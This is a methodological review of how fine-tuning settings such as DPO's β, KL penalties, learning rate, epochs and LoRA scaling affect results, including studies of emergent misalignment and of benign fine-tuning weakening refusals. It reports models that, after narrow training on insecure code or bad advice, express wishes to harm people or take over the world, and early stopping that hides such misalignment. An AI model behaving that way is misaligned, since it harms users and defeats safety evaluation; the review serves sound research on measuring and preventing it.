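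Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant. The gradient then becomes −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −½ for every β, and the best policy stays the same. With SGD, this is equivalent to ordinary DPO with the learning rate divided by β, so he doesn't claim that it beats well-tuned DPO. In eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3, he found no statistically significant difference.

### What AdamW cancels

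Most practitioners train with AdamW, and its rescaling of gradients largely cancels the β in front of the sigmoid. To see why, write the gradient as β·h, where h is everything else. Let m be the running average of h and s the running estimate of its typical size. Leaving out weight decay, the size of the step is

η·β·m/(β·s + ε) = η·m/(s + ε/β)

where ε is the small constant in Adam's denominator, usually 10⁻⁸. The β in front cancels unless β is so small that ε/β is comparable to s. From his training logs, Kruzhilov estimates that the two are equal at the start of training when β is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, and about 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2, a state-space model, on HH-RLHF. Both thresholds fall as training continues. DPO users typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.2, at least a thousand times higher.

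His AdamW experiments agree with this. Qwen3-4B barely changed at β = 10⁻⁶ or below, but it learned clearly at β = 0.001. The dead zone and the peak may therefore rarely appear in ordinary DPO training. The evidence also comes from one preprint by a single author, who trained models of at most 4 billion parameters with LoRA. His warning about loss values is more general because it follows from the loss formula, so it applies to any optimiser.

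AdamW doesn't cancel the β inside the sigmoid. Runs with different β should start at about the same speed and separate only once their margins are large enough for the higher-β run to slow down. In a short run, or at a low learning rate, β may have hardly any effect, so a researcher who tests it only in short runs could wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

### Sweeps of β and the learning rate

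Experiments with AdamW disagree about whether β should be small or large. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, argue that a higher β makes training more stable and permits larger learning rates, but lowers the best accuracy the model can reach. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions from a stronger model, and tested it on the MATH-500 benchmark:

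| β | Learning rate | Peak accuracy | How they chose the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 80.9%, then collapse | To match initial step sizes |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 80.3% | To match initial step sizes |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 78.3% | To match initial step sizes |
| 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 82.3% | Best in a sweep |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 81.2% | Best in a sweep |

The first three runs have the same η·β, so their initial steps would match under SGD. Under AdamW, the steps should be proportional to the learning rate, and so about a hundred times smaller at β = 0.1 than at β = 0.001. Xu and colleagues report that the initial steps were similar, which is hard to explain unless they measured the learning rate times the raw gradient. If the steps did differ, the low learning rate could explain both the stability and the lower accuracy of the high-β runs.

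The two tuned runs are a better comparison, but both did best at the same learning rate, so these sweeps don't show that a higher β needs a higher rate. The best checkpoints also differ by only 1.1 points in accuracy. When Xu and colleagues retested DPO with β = 0.001 and the same learning rate, using more samples per problem and different evaluation software, the accuracy was 81.3%, one point lower than before.

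They also tried removing β. In this limit, training raises the average log-probability of the tokens in correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, accuracy peaked at about 80.8% and then collapsed, while a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ gave 81.7%. When they reduced the weight on incorrect solutions from 1 to 0.8, training at 10⁻⁶ no longer collapsed, and accuracy also reached 81.7%. Varying this weight only at 10⁻⁶ would have made equal weighting look much worse than it is.

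A much larger β did best in an experiment with noisy preferences. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on arithmetic problems that it had solved in all eight attempts. Both solutions in each pair were correct, and the model itself had judged which was better. Its rankings agreed only weakly with those of a stronger model, with an average rank correlation of 0.15. They then measured its accuracy on harder problems:

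| β | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10.6% |
| 0.1 | 5.1% |
| 0.3 | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 13.6% |

At β = 5, a pair loses most of its influence once the margin reaches 0.44, compared with 22 at β = 0.1. The large β therefore limits how much the model learns from any one pair, which helps if many of the labels are nearly arbitrary. All five runs had the same learning rate and number of epochs, so a lower rate or a shorter run might have made β = 0.1 work. The best β was also the highest Hiss and colleagues tried. Even the best run did worse than ordinary supervised training on correct solutions, which reached 14.6%.

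A language model that sees the same noisy preference pairs for four epochs can learn the noise. In Kruzhilov's version of the derivation, DPO's β equals the KL coefficient divided by the scale of the annotators' noise, so noisier preferences call for a smaller β. But that value comes from a model of how annotators choose, and it doesn't protect against overfitting.

Changing β can't supply information that the labels lack. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* that, at any value of β, DPO underfits pairs on which annotators are almost evenly split. Both answers had the same score in about 17% of the UltraFeedback pairs they examined.

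### SimPO's paired coefficients

SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and has a second coefficient, γ. Its loss is

L = −log σ(β·m − γ)

where m is the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The sigmoid reaches its midpoint when m = γ/β, so this ratio sets the margin that training aims for. If a researcher raises β from 2 to 10 and leaves γ at 1, the target falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The sweep then changes both the sharpness of the loss and its target. To vary only the sharpness, the researcher has to raise γ to 5 as well. A grid for SimPO should therefore use β and γ/β as its two factors.

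Even at a fixed γ/β ratio, β changes the size of the gradient, β·σ(γ − β·m). For a pair with m = 0, the size is 1.46 when β = 2 and γ = 1, and 9.93 when β = 10 and γ = 5. AdamW cancels most of this difference, as it does in DPO.

Xu and colleagues compared these two settings. The run with β = 10 collapsed later and had a slightly lower peak accuracy. However, it also used a lower learning rate than the other run (3 × 10⁻⁷ rather than 5 × 10⁻⁷), which could have delayed the collapse.

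### KL penalties in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, β multiplies an explicit KL penalty, but how far the policy moves also depends on the scale of the rewards. The reward r and β appear in the formula for the best policy only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the reference model chooses between two answers with equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy picks the better answer 73% of the time. Doubling the rewards or halving β raises this to 88% and triples the KL from 0.11 to 0.33.

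Real runs often stop before they reach the best policy, and early in training the penalty has little effect. *LoGRA* (2026) shows why. Let a be the fraction of a proposed weight update that training applies, and p_v(a) the resulting probability of token v. The KL between the old and new distributions is

K(a) = Σ_v p_v(0)·log(p_v(0)/p_v(a))

The KL's slope at a = 0 is −Σ_v p_v′(0), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. For small updates, the KL therefore grows with the square of the distance moved.

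A simplified model shows how the settings combine. Suppose that moving the weights a distance a in a fixed direction raises the reward by g·a and the KL by q·a². The penalised objective is

g·a − β·q·a²

The objective is highest at a = g/(2βq), where the KL is g²/(4β²q). A tenth of the way to this maximum, the penalty cancels only a tenth of the pull from the reward. Until the policy gets close to the maximum, how far it has moved depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of updates. If k updates of size η all point the same way, the policy moves a distance of η·k and the KL is q·η²·k².

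| Change | KL early in training, with AdamW | KL at the balance point |
|---|---|---|
| Double the learning rate | ×4 | Same |
| Double the number of updates | ×4 | Same |
| Double β | Almost the same | ÷4 |
| Double every reward | Almost the same | ×4 |

Real updates don't all point the same way, so the exact factors will differ. But the table shows how two teams could test the same values of β and disagree about whether β matters. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) similarly notes that the penalty may have little influence near the reference but holds the policy back when it needs to move far.

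The right settings also depend on the algorithm and its code. GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of answers to the same prompt, so doubling every reward has no effect. The same β can produce different penalties in different software. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that an unbiased estimate of the KL can still give a biased gradient, depending on how the code uses it. Configurations with unbiased gradients produced models that performed better, both on tasks like those in training and on unfamiliar ones.

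In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested whether a KL penalty does more than limit how far a policy moves. They trained policies against an imperfect reward model and scored them with a larger one that stood in for human judgement. At a given KL, a stronger penalty raised the imperfect model's score but didn't measurably improve the larger model's score. In their setting, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warned that this result could depend on the hyperparameters.

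Recent papers differ on whether to keep the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four papers from 2025 that got better performance without it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* warns that training with no constraint often leads to incoherent output. *A Comedy of Estimators* finds that the penalty can stabilise training when an outdated copy of the policy wrote the answers. These findings may be compatible, because a low learning rate or a short run can keep the policy close to the reference without a penalty, while more aggressive training may need one.

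### Comparing runs at the same KL

Since many settings affect how far the policy moves, researchers should measure its KL from the reference model and plot each run's score against it, with one point per saved checkpoint. To estimate the KL, they can sample the trained policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts and average log(π/π_ref) per token. If the curves of two methods coincide, the methods may differ only in how far they moved the model, and a change in learning rate or run length could make up the difference. If one curve is higher, that method scores better at the same KL.

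*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses such plots for models fine-tuned on maths problems, with hyperparameters ranging from cautious to aggressive. Until overfitting began, the same KL limit described the runs across models and sizes.

Kruzhilov's dense sweep shows why the whole curve is useful. Because KL rises and then falls as β increases, he obtained similar distances from very different values of β:

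| Smaller β | KL per token | Average margin | Larger β | KL per token | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 45 |
| 0.0015 | 0.61 | 73 | 0.0075 | 0.66 | 91 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 0.005 | 0.84 | 120 |

The two runs in the last row are almost interchangeable. In the first row, the run with the larger β reached a 60% higher margin at a slightly smaller distance. Kruzhilov doesn't explain this difference and cautions against assuming a general relationship between KL and margin.

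A single KL figure also doesn't show where the model changed. An average of 0.1 per token could mean a small change on every prompt, or a KL of 1.0 on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest. KL measured on the training prompts can miss changes on other prompts, including in how the model handles harmful requests. A policy that learns to write answers twice as long can also double its KL per answer without changing its KL per token.

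Small KL values need careful interpretation. If a model's probability of answering "yes" rises from 50% to 55%, the KL for that token is only 0.005, but the change could matter in a safety test. Sampling noise can be about as large. One of Kruzhilov's runs that stayed close to the reference model had an estimated KL of −0.003, although the true value can't be negative.

Matching runs on KL also changes what the comparison measures, because KL is a result of training, not a setting. A method that improves the model by moving it further from the reference model may show no advantage at equal KL, even if other methods become unstable before they reach that distance. Finding out which method produces the best model also requires comparing each method's best score after tuning β, the learning rate and the run length together.

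## Setting learning rate and epochs in emergent-misalignment experiments

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The fine-tuned model sometimes answered questions unrelated to code by expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. A version fine-tuned on secure code didn't behave this way. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

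The GPT-4o runs lasted one epoch at the default settings of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They show that the effect exists at one learning rate and run length, but not how it depends on either. So in any later comparison between models or datasets, a model that seems resistant may simply have been trained less.

### Evidence that misalignment comes from overtraining

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model with LoRA for one epoch of 43 steps, on insecure code in some runs and secure code in others, and used two random seeds for nearly all models. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and another language model scored every completion from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned).

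They measured the alignment gap, which is the average score after training on secure code minus the average after training on insecure code. The subtraction controls for harm that any fine-tuning might do. They counted a run as showing emergent misalignment if the gap was positive and statistically significant.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
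| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | −1.46 to 0.33 | −0.48 to 0.35 | Neither |

Only two of the 12 models showed the effect consistently. To find out when it began, Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and tracked how much of the insecure-coding skill each model had learned. In the seven runs with a significant gap, the models had learned an average of 93% of their final skill by the last checkpoint without a significant gap. The figure was at least 90% in five of these runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task with one seed and 100% with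 the other, and it then trained for another 32 steps.

OpenAI's service doesn't give users intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the misalignment gap fell from 2.38 to 0.56 on a ten-point scale, a 76.5% reduction. However, their table of GPT-4o results lists a gap of 13.4 percentage points at the default rate on the same benchmark, equivalent to 1.34 on the ten-point scale, and they don't explain the difference. Starting from 1.34, the reduction would be 58%. They tried only one reduced rate, but the result is good evidence that the learning rate alone can greatly change the outcome.

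### How safe the early checkpoints are

Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if its gap is not significant at the 5% level, but a non-significant gap may not be zero. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a gap of 1.34 had a p-value of 0.205, which implies a standard error of about 1.06. A checkpoint of that model could therefore have a gap of about two points and still count as safe, while a gap of 1.02 was clearly significant for Qwen3-235B. An equivalence test would suit the claim better because it checks whether the gap is smaller than a stated amount.

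They also tested early-stopped models with system prompts meant to bring out bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the 36% of the version trained on secure code than to the 74% of the version fully trained on insecure code. Under several such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and far above the secure version's 21% to 27%. Stopping early therefore seems to have hidden much of the misalignment in Qwen3-235B without preventing it.

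Early stopping also worked much less well on other data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned on the same benchmark. The last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4 for 11 of the models, and the twelfth had no safe checkpoint. The paper contrasts an onset at 93% of progress for code with 38.6% for medical advice, but the code figure measures progress on the task, while the medical figure measures progress in lowering the training loss. The step counts are a fairer comparison, and they still show a much earlier onset for medical advice, perhaps because bad advice to patients is already close to what the benchmark tests.

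The number of runs that show damage also depends on the benchmark. Thirteen of the insecure-code runs showed significant damage on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, compared with seven on the alignment benchmark. Some of those 13 used models with 8 billion parameters that had no significant alignment gap. In two runs, truthfulness fell so early that stopping training early could not prevent the loss and still let the model learn the task.

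### Model size or training intensity

Schreiber and Goldstein report that the gap correlates with model size across 13 models (r = 0.67, p = 0.012), including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters. They caution that the correlation could depend on the largest models or reflect differences between model families. Among the nine models below 200 billion parameters, the correlation calculated from their published gaps is only about 0.3, which is far from significant with so few models.

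The learning rate probably changed along with model size, which is a more basic problem. Schreiber and Goldstein set each model's rate using "established scaling heuristics", but they don't list the rates in the main text or the appendices. A heuristic that lowers the rate too little for large models would set their rates too high relative to the best rate for their size. If misalignment comes from overtraining, as the paper argues, those models would then be more misaligned even if size itself had no effect.

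The GPT-4o experiment shows that the learning rate can have an effect this large. Lowering it 33-fold reduced the gap by 1.82 points, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 among the open models had a larger average gap. However, a reasonable heuristic for the learning rate would probably be off by much less than a factor of 33.

Their measure of task learning can't rule out this explanation, because it compares each model with its own final checkpoint:

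task progress = (initial security score − current score) / (initial score − final score)

Every model reaches 100% at the end of its run, even one that has barely learned to write insecure code, so two models at 100% may have learned very different amounts. The measure is useful for timing within a run, but comparing model sizes requires an absolute score or the loss on held-out examples of the task.

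The correlation was stronger for medical advice (r = 0.90), which Schreiber and Goldstein treat as confirmation. But if they set the learning rates in the same way, the second experiment has the same confound. The other evidence they cite on model size is mixed. Chua and colleagues found that training on bad medical advice produced about 42% misaligned answers in a model with 32 billion parameters and 0% to 9% in one with 8 billion. Dickson and colleagues found a weak trend in the opposite direction between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

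In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) produced broad misalignment in small models, with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, by training them on bad advice and similar data. The threshold near 200 billion parameters that Schreiber and Goldstein suggest may therefore apply only to insecure code, or only to the amount of training they used.

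To separate the effect of model size from that of training intensity, a researcher could take several sizes from one model family, sweep the learning rate at each size and plot the gap against held-out task loss. If the curves for all sizes coincide, size affects the gap only by changing how well the model learns the task. If larger models have a bigger gap at the same loss, size has an effect of its own.

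### Evidence that schedules and rates matter little

Other experiments make misalignment look insensitive to training settings. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a learning-rate schedule that would teach a model its narrow task without the broad harm. They trained one 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using cosine schedules with and without restarts and cyclic schedules in which the rate repeatedly rises and falls. Their abstract reports no case among 29 schedules in which alignment was better and training loss was similar or lower.

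The detailed results are slightly less absolute. Zhang and colleagues looked at every pair of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, and recorded the largest difference in score on a 100-point scale:

| Evaluation questions | Number of questions | Largest advantage of a lower-loss run | Correlation between loss and alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 | 0.83 |
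| Harmfulness questions | 24 | 14.4 | 0.44 |
| Harmfulness questions | 320 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 | 0.42 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 0.51 |

There are exceptions, but they shrink as the number of questions grows, as they would if most were sampling noise. The 29 runs form 406 pairs, so the largest difference among them is bound to be well above zero. The positive correlations are more informative. Runs that fitted the bad advice less closely tended to stay better aligned, whatever their schedule.

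This is a narrow test. The runs used one model, one dataset, LoRA and about 300 steps, and the example training curves cover only two learning rates, a factor of three apart. But Zhang and colleagues also compared loss with alignment across other models and datasets, and in most cases misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell.

Askin and colleagues studied a different process, subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from apparently harmless data. They report that their results were "largely robust" to learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0003, but they give detailed results only for the best rate in each sweep. The teachers had become misaligned through narrow fine-tuning, and the students trained for three epochs, by which time their misalignment had levelled off. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on harmful data, they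 used a single rate of 0.0001 for one epoch, so the sweep does not measure how sensitive that step is to the learning rate.

### How both findings can hold

The range that Askin and colleagues call robust is 30-fold, and the reduction that removed most of GPT-4o's misalignment was 33-fold. The size of the change therefore can't explain why only the reduction mattered. A better explanation is that misalignment depends on how closely the model has fitted the training data, and that the experiments covered different parts of the curve relating the two.

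An invented example shows how this could work. Let u be the learning rate times the number of steps, in arbitrary units, and suppose that

- the training loss exceeds its floor by 1/(1 + u)
- the task score is 1 − e^(−u)
- the share of misaligned answers is 40% × u⁴/(u⁴ + 6⁴)

With the number of steps fixed and u = 10 at the reference rate, the results are:

| Learning rate relative to the reference | Excess training loss | Task score | Misaligned answers |
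|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 63% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 95% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 100% | 35% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 100% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 100% | 40% |

A researcher who tested only the settings in the last three rows would conclude that the learning rate hardly matters, while one who compared the second and third rows would conclude that a lower rate removes nearly all the misalignment and barely hurts task performance. Changing the schedule without changing the sum of the learning rates would have no effect, because u and the loss would stay the same.

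The task score levels off long before the loss does, so a model can seem to have finished learning before it becomes misaligned. It can also reach "97.7% of task performance" with a much higher training loss. The example also reproduces the confound with size: if a heuristic gave a small model u = 3 and a large one u = 10, their task scores would be 95% and 100%, but their misalignment would be 2% and 35%.

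Real training is messier, because a high enough learning rate makes the model produce nonsense, and runs with the same settings but different seeds can differ. Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A low rate may also lead to a different solution rather than slower progress towards the same one. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a low rate might help models find narrower solutions, whereas Zhang and colleagues looked for such solutions by varying the schedule and found none. Comparing a low-rate run with a default-rate run at the same training loss would settle the question, but for GPT-4o this would require checkpoints that OpenAI doesn't provide.

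### What more epochs can change

One epoch can mean different amounts of training, depending on the dataset size and batch size. Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400 examples in batches of 128, so an epoch took 43 steps. Askin and colleagues used 4,100 examples in batches of 16, so it took about 257. A model that looks resistant after 43 steps might not after 257. Step counts aren't directly comparable either, because larger batches give less noisy steps.

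The number of epochs can also change which training method looks most dangerous. Askin and colleagues compared three ways for a student to learn from a misaligned teacher. In supervised training, the student imitates the teacher's written answers. In off-policy distillation, it matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores the tokens. These are the average percentages of misaligned answers for a student with 8 billion parameters:

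| Method | After one epoch | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 31.9 | 33.0 | 33.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 34.8 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| Off-policy distillation | 40.2 | 43.0 | 43.5 |

On-policy distillation looks only slightly worse than supervised training after one epoch, but after three epochs it is nearly level with off-policy distillation. A grid of one-epoch runs would mainly have measured how fast each method learns.

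Defences can also fail with longer training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified a small set of internal features that control misaligned behaviour in an 8-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned the model with a penalty for strengthening them. Averaged over six kinds of harmful data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. It raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and lowered performance on the narrow task by about 4%. But the misalignment returned with prolonged fine-tuning, and their evidence suggests that it did so through other features or layers.

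Adding epochs can also mean changing the schedule, because if the learning rate decays to zero over one epoch, the model won't update in a second. Suppose one-epoch runs decay linearly from 0.0001 to zero, while longer runs use a constant 0.00005. The learning rates would have the same sum over the first epoch, but only the one-epoch runs would have lowered theirs by the end of it. The one-epoch results therefore shouldn't serve as the first point on a curve over epochs.

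A defence should also beat simply training less. If it lowers task performance by 4%, it should be compared with an undefended run that ends at 96% of full performance, either because it was stopped early or because it used a lower learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that this baseline would be hard to beat for insecure code. For medical advice, it would be easy to beat because the undefended model becomes misaligned within a few steps.

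### LoRA rank and the optimiser

Studies of emergent misalignment often report LoRA's rank r and its coefficient α as if these fixed the strength of training. LoRA adds a product of two small matrices to each frozen weight matrix W:

W_new = W + s·B·A

Here r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and s is a multiplier. The ordinary formula sets s = α/r, while a variant called rank-stabilised LoRA sets s = α/√r. With r = 32 and α = 64, s is 2 under the ordinary formula and 11.3 under the variant.

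AdamW rescales gradients, so a step changes the entries of B by roughly the learning rate, whatever the value of s. The full weight matrix therefore changes in proportion to s times the learning rate. Two studies with the same r, α and learning rate can differ by a factor of 5.7 in how fast they move the model, depending on which formula they use for s. Askin and colleagues state that they used the rank-stabilised form. Schreiber and Goldstein give the same r and α but don't say which formula they used.

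A sweep over rank has the same problem, because changing r at a fixed α also changes s. Even if s is kept constant, the best learning rate may change because the number of trainable weights does. If a higher rank produces more misalignment at a fixed learning rate, the cause could be the added capacity or a closer fit to the data. Plotting misalignment against training loss for each rank would help separate these explanations.

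Comparisons between optimisers also need care, because the same learning rate can produce updates of different sizes in AdamW and Muon. A researcher who finds less misalignment with one optimiser should check whether that optimiser is just fitting the harmful data more slowly.

### Reporting misalignment as a curve

Reporting only the final checkpoint can exaggerate differences between models. At the end of training with the first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a gap of 3.06 and Qwen3-235B a gap of 1.02, so DeepSeek-V3.1 looks three times as susceptible. But neither model had a significant gap when it had learned most of its task (93% at step 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 97% at step 24 for Qwen3-235B). Much of the final difference may come from how long each model continued to train after those steps.

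A more informative report would plot the share of misaligned answers against training steps, with a curve for each seed and a control trained on harmless data at the same settings. It would then compare models or datasets at matched task performance. Since task scores level off early, it should also plot misalignment against the loss on held-out examples of the task. (Ideally every cell would have its own tuned learning rate, but the curves help even when that is too expensive.)

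The control is necessary because ordinary fine-tuning can also do some damage, including to a model's refusals. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum and found broad misalignment even with the highest-voted answers, though less than with the lowest-voted ones. Without the highest-voted set, they would have attributed all of the misalignment to bad answers.

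Experiments should report coherence scores alongside every misalignment score. Askin and colleagues count an answer as emergently misaligned only if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Suppose all of a model's answers are coherent and 30% of them are misaligned. If a higher learning rate makes half of the answers incoherent but leaves 30% of the coherent ones misaligned, the reported rate falls from 30% to 15%, and the higher learning rate wrongly appears safer.

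Refusals have the opposite effect on the figure. Askin and colleagues leave them out of the total, so a model that gives 200 misaligned answers, 400 acceptable ones and 400 refusals has a rate of 33%. Only 20% of its responses were misaligned. Both ways of counting are defensible, but if the refusal rate changes with the learning rate or the number of epochs, readers need to see it separately.

Effects of the data's surface features can also be mistaken for effects of training. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of aligned examples seemed to erase earlier misalignment almost at once. The researchers traced most of this to a difference in response length between the datasets. After they equalised the lengths while preserving the meaning, the models again cycled between misalignment and realignment. An unusually abrupt change in a curve is therefore a reason to compare the lengths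 and formats of the training answers before attributing the change to the learning rate or the number of examples.

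## Measuring how far ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the new data is harmless. Qi and colleagues reported this effect in 2023, after fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of everyday instructions and answers.

Estimates of how much ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals vary widely. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on the full Alpaca and Dolly datasets and had GPT-4 rate its answers to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5. The average rating rose from 1.18 before fine-tuning to 1.38 with Alpaca and 1.61 with Dolly. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation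 Consistency*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on Dolly, and after four epochs it fulfilled 73% to 82% of the unsafe requests in their benchmark. These results are hard to compare directly because the models, requests, scales and training settings all differed.

### Why the effect depends on training settings

Researchers often remove safety-related questions from these datasets, so nothing in the training loss rewards refusing. To see how fine-tuning changes Llama-2-7B-Chat internally, Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful exchanges from the original model's activations. After LoRA fine-tuning, the classifiers' accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every layer.

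Fine-tuning can weaken refusals more as it moves the weights further, and smaller batches mean more steps per epoch. Three epochs on 15,000 examples take about 700 steps with a batch size of 64 and 11,250 with a batch size of 4. Someone who shrinks the batch to fit a cheaper processor but keeps the same learning rate may therefore weaken refusals more, even with the same data.

The training data also matters. Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It ended up far less harmful than after training on the original answers, so LoRA and reduced numerical precision can't explain most of the damage. A model has little to learn from its own answers, so training on them probably changes its weights less.

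### How much better settings can help

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the weakening to poor optimisation choices. They fine-tuned Llama models on the instruction datasets Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA, varying the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps. Well-chosen settings reduced the share of unsafe responses to adversarial prompts from 16% to about 5%. A defence tested only against the 16% baseline could therefore get credit for an improvement that better settings alone would have produced.

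They report that the better settings maintained the model's utility, but this doesn't establish that both models learned the new data equally well. A model that barely changes during fine-tuning keeps both its general ability and its refusals. It is hard to check how well each model learned Alpaca because the dataset has no standard accuracy test. As with emergent misalignment, the remedy is to match the runs on held-out loss before comparing them.

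Kwak and colleagues identified unsafe responses by keyword matching, which typically counts an answer as unsafe if it contains no stock refusal phrase. This method can count gibberish and harmless advice as unsafe, so some of the fall from 16% to 5% could come from fewer gibberish answers.

They also propose keeping an exponential moving average of the weights during fine-tuning, and report that this beats methods that need extra safety data. If the average starts at the original weights and keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, the original weights still make up 37% of the average after 1,000 steps. Averaging may therefore protect refusals partly by keeping the model closer to where it started, so it needs to be compared with a lower learning rate at the same task loss.

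Guan and colleagues found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above about 5 × 10⁻⁵. They suggest a lower rate as a simple precaution. But they trained all the model's weights on 100 harmless-looking examples chosen for doing unusual damage to refusals. That levelling-off point may differ for ordinary data, and for LoRA, which usually needs a higher learning rate.

### Why SaLoRA and SafeLoRA scores can't be ranked

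Researchers have proposed many ways to preserve safety during LoRA fine-tuning. *CSULoRA* (2026) lists seven families of methods and adds another. SafeLoRA and SaLoRA are two of the best known.

SafeLoRA, from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, corrects the adapter (LoRA's added matrices) after training. For each layer, it computes

V = W_aligned − W_base

C = V·Vᵀ/‖V‖

where W_aligned holds the chat model's weights and W_base those of the model before chat and safety training. If the adapter's update ΔW points in a sufficiently different direction from C·ΔW, SafeLoRA replaces it with C·ΔW.

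SaLoRA changes the training itself. It adds a fixed matrix that removes from the adapter's output the directions in which the layer responds most strongly to about 300 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. It also changes the adapter's initial values.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, point out that the two methods' developers fine-tuned different layers and used different ranks, learning rates and numbers of epochs. The developers also used different harmful questions and judges. A better score for one method could therefore come from gentler training, easier questions or a more lenient judge. Comparing each method's improvement over its own undefended baseline doesn't solve the problem, because a defence that prevents most of a small loss might fail against a larger one.

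Settings also varied within the SafeLoRA experiments. Hsu and colleagues used rank 8 and adapted only the query and value layers throughout, but changed other settings to improve task performance:

| Model and data | Examples | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, harmful examples | 100 | 0.00005 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Llama-3, harmful examples | 100 | 0.001 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
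| Llama-2, dialogue summaries and harmful examples | 1,100 | 0.00005 | 5 | 5 | 1,100 |
| Llama-3, dialogue summaries and harmful examples | 1,100 | 0.0001 | 32 | 3 | 103 |

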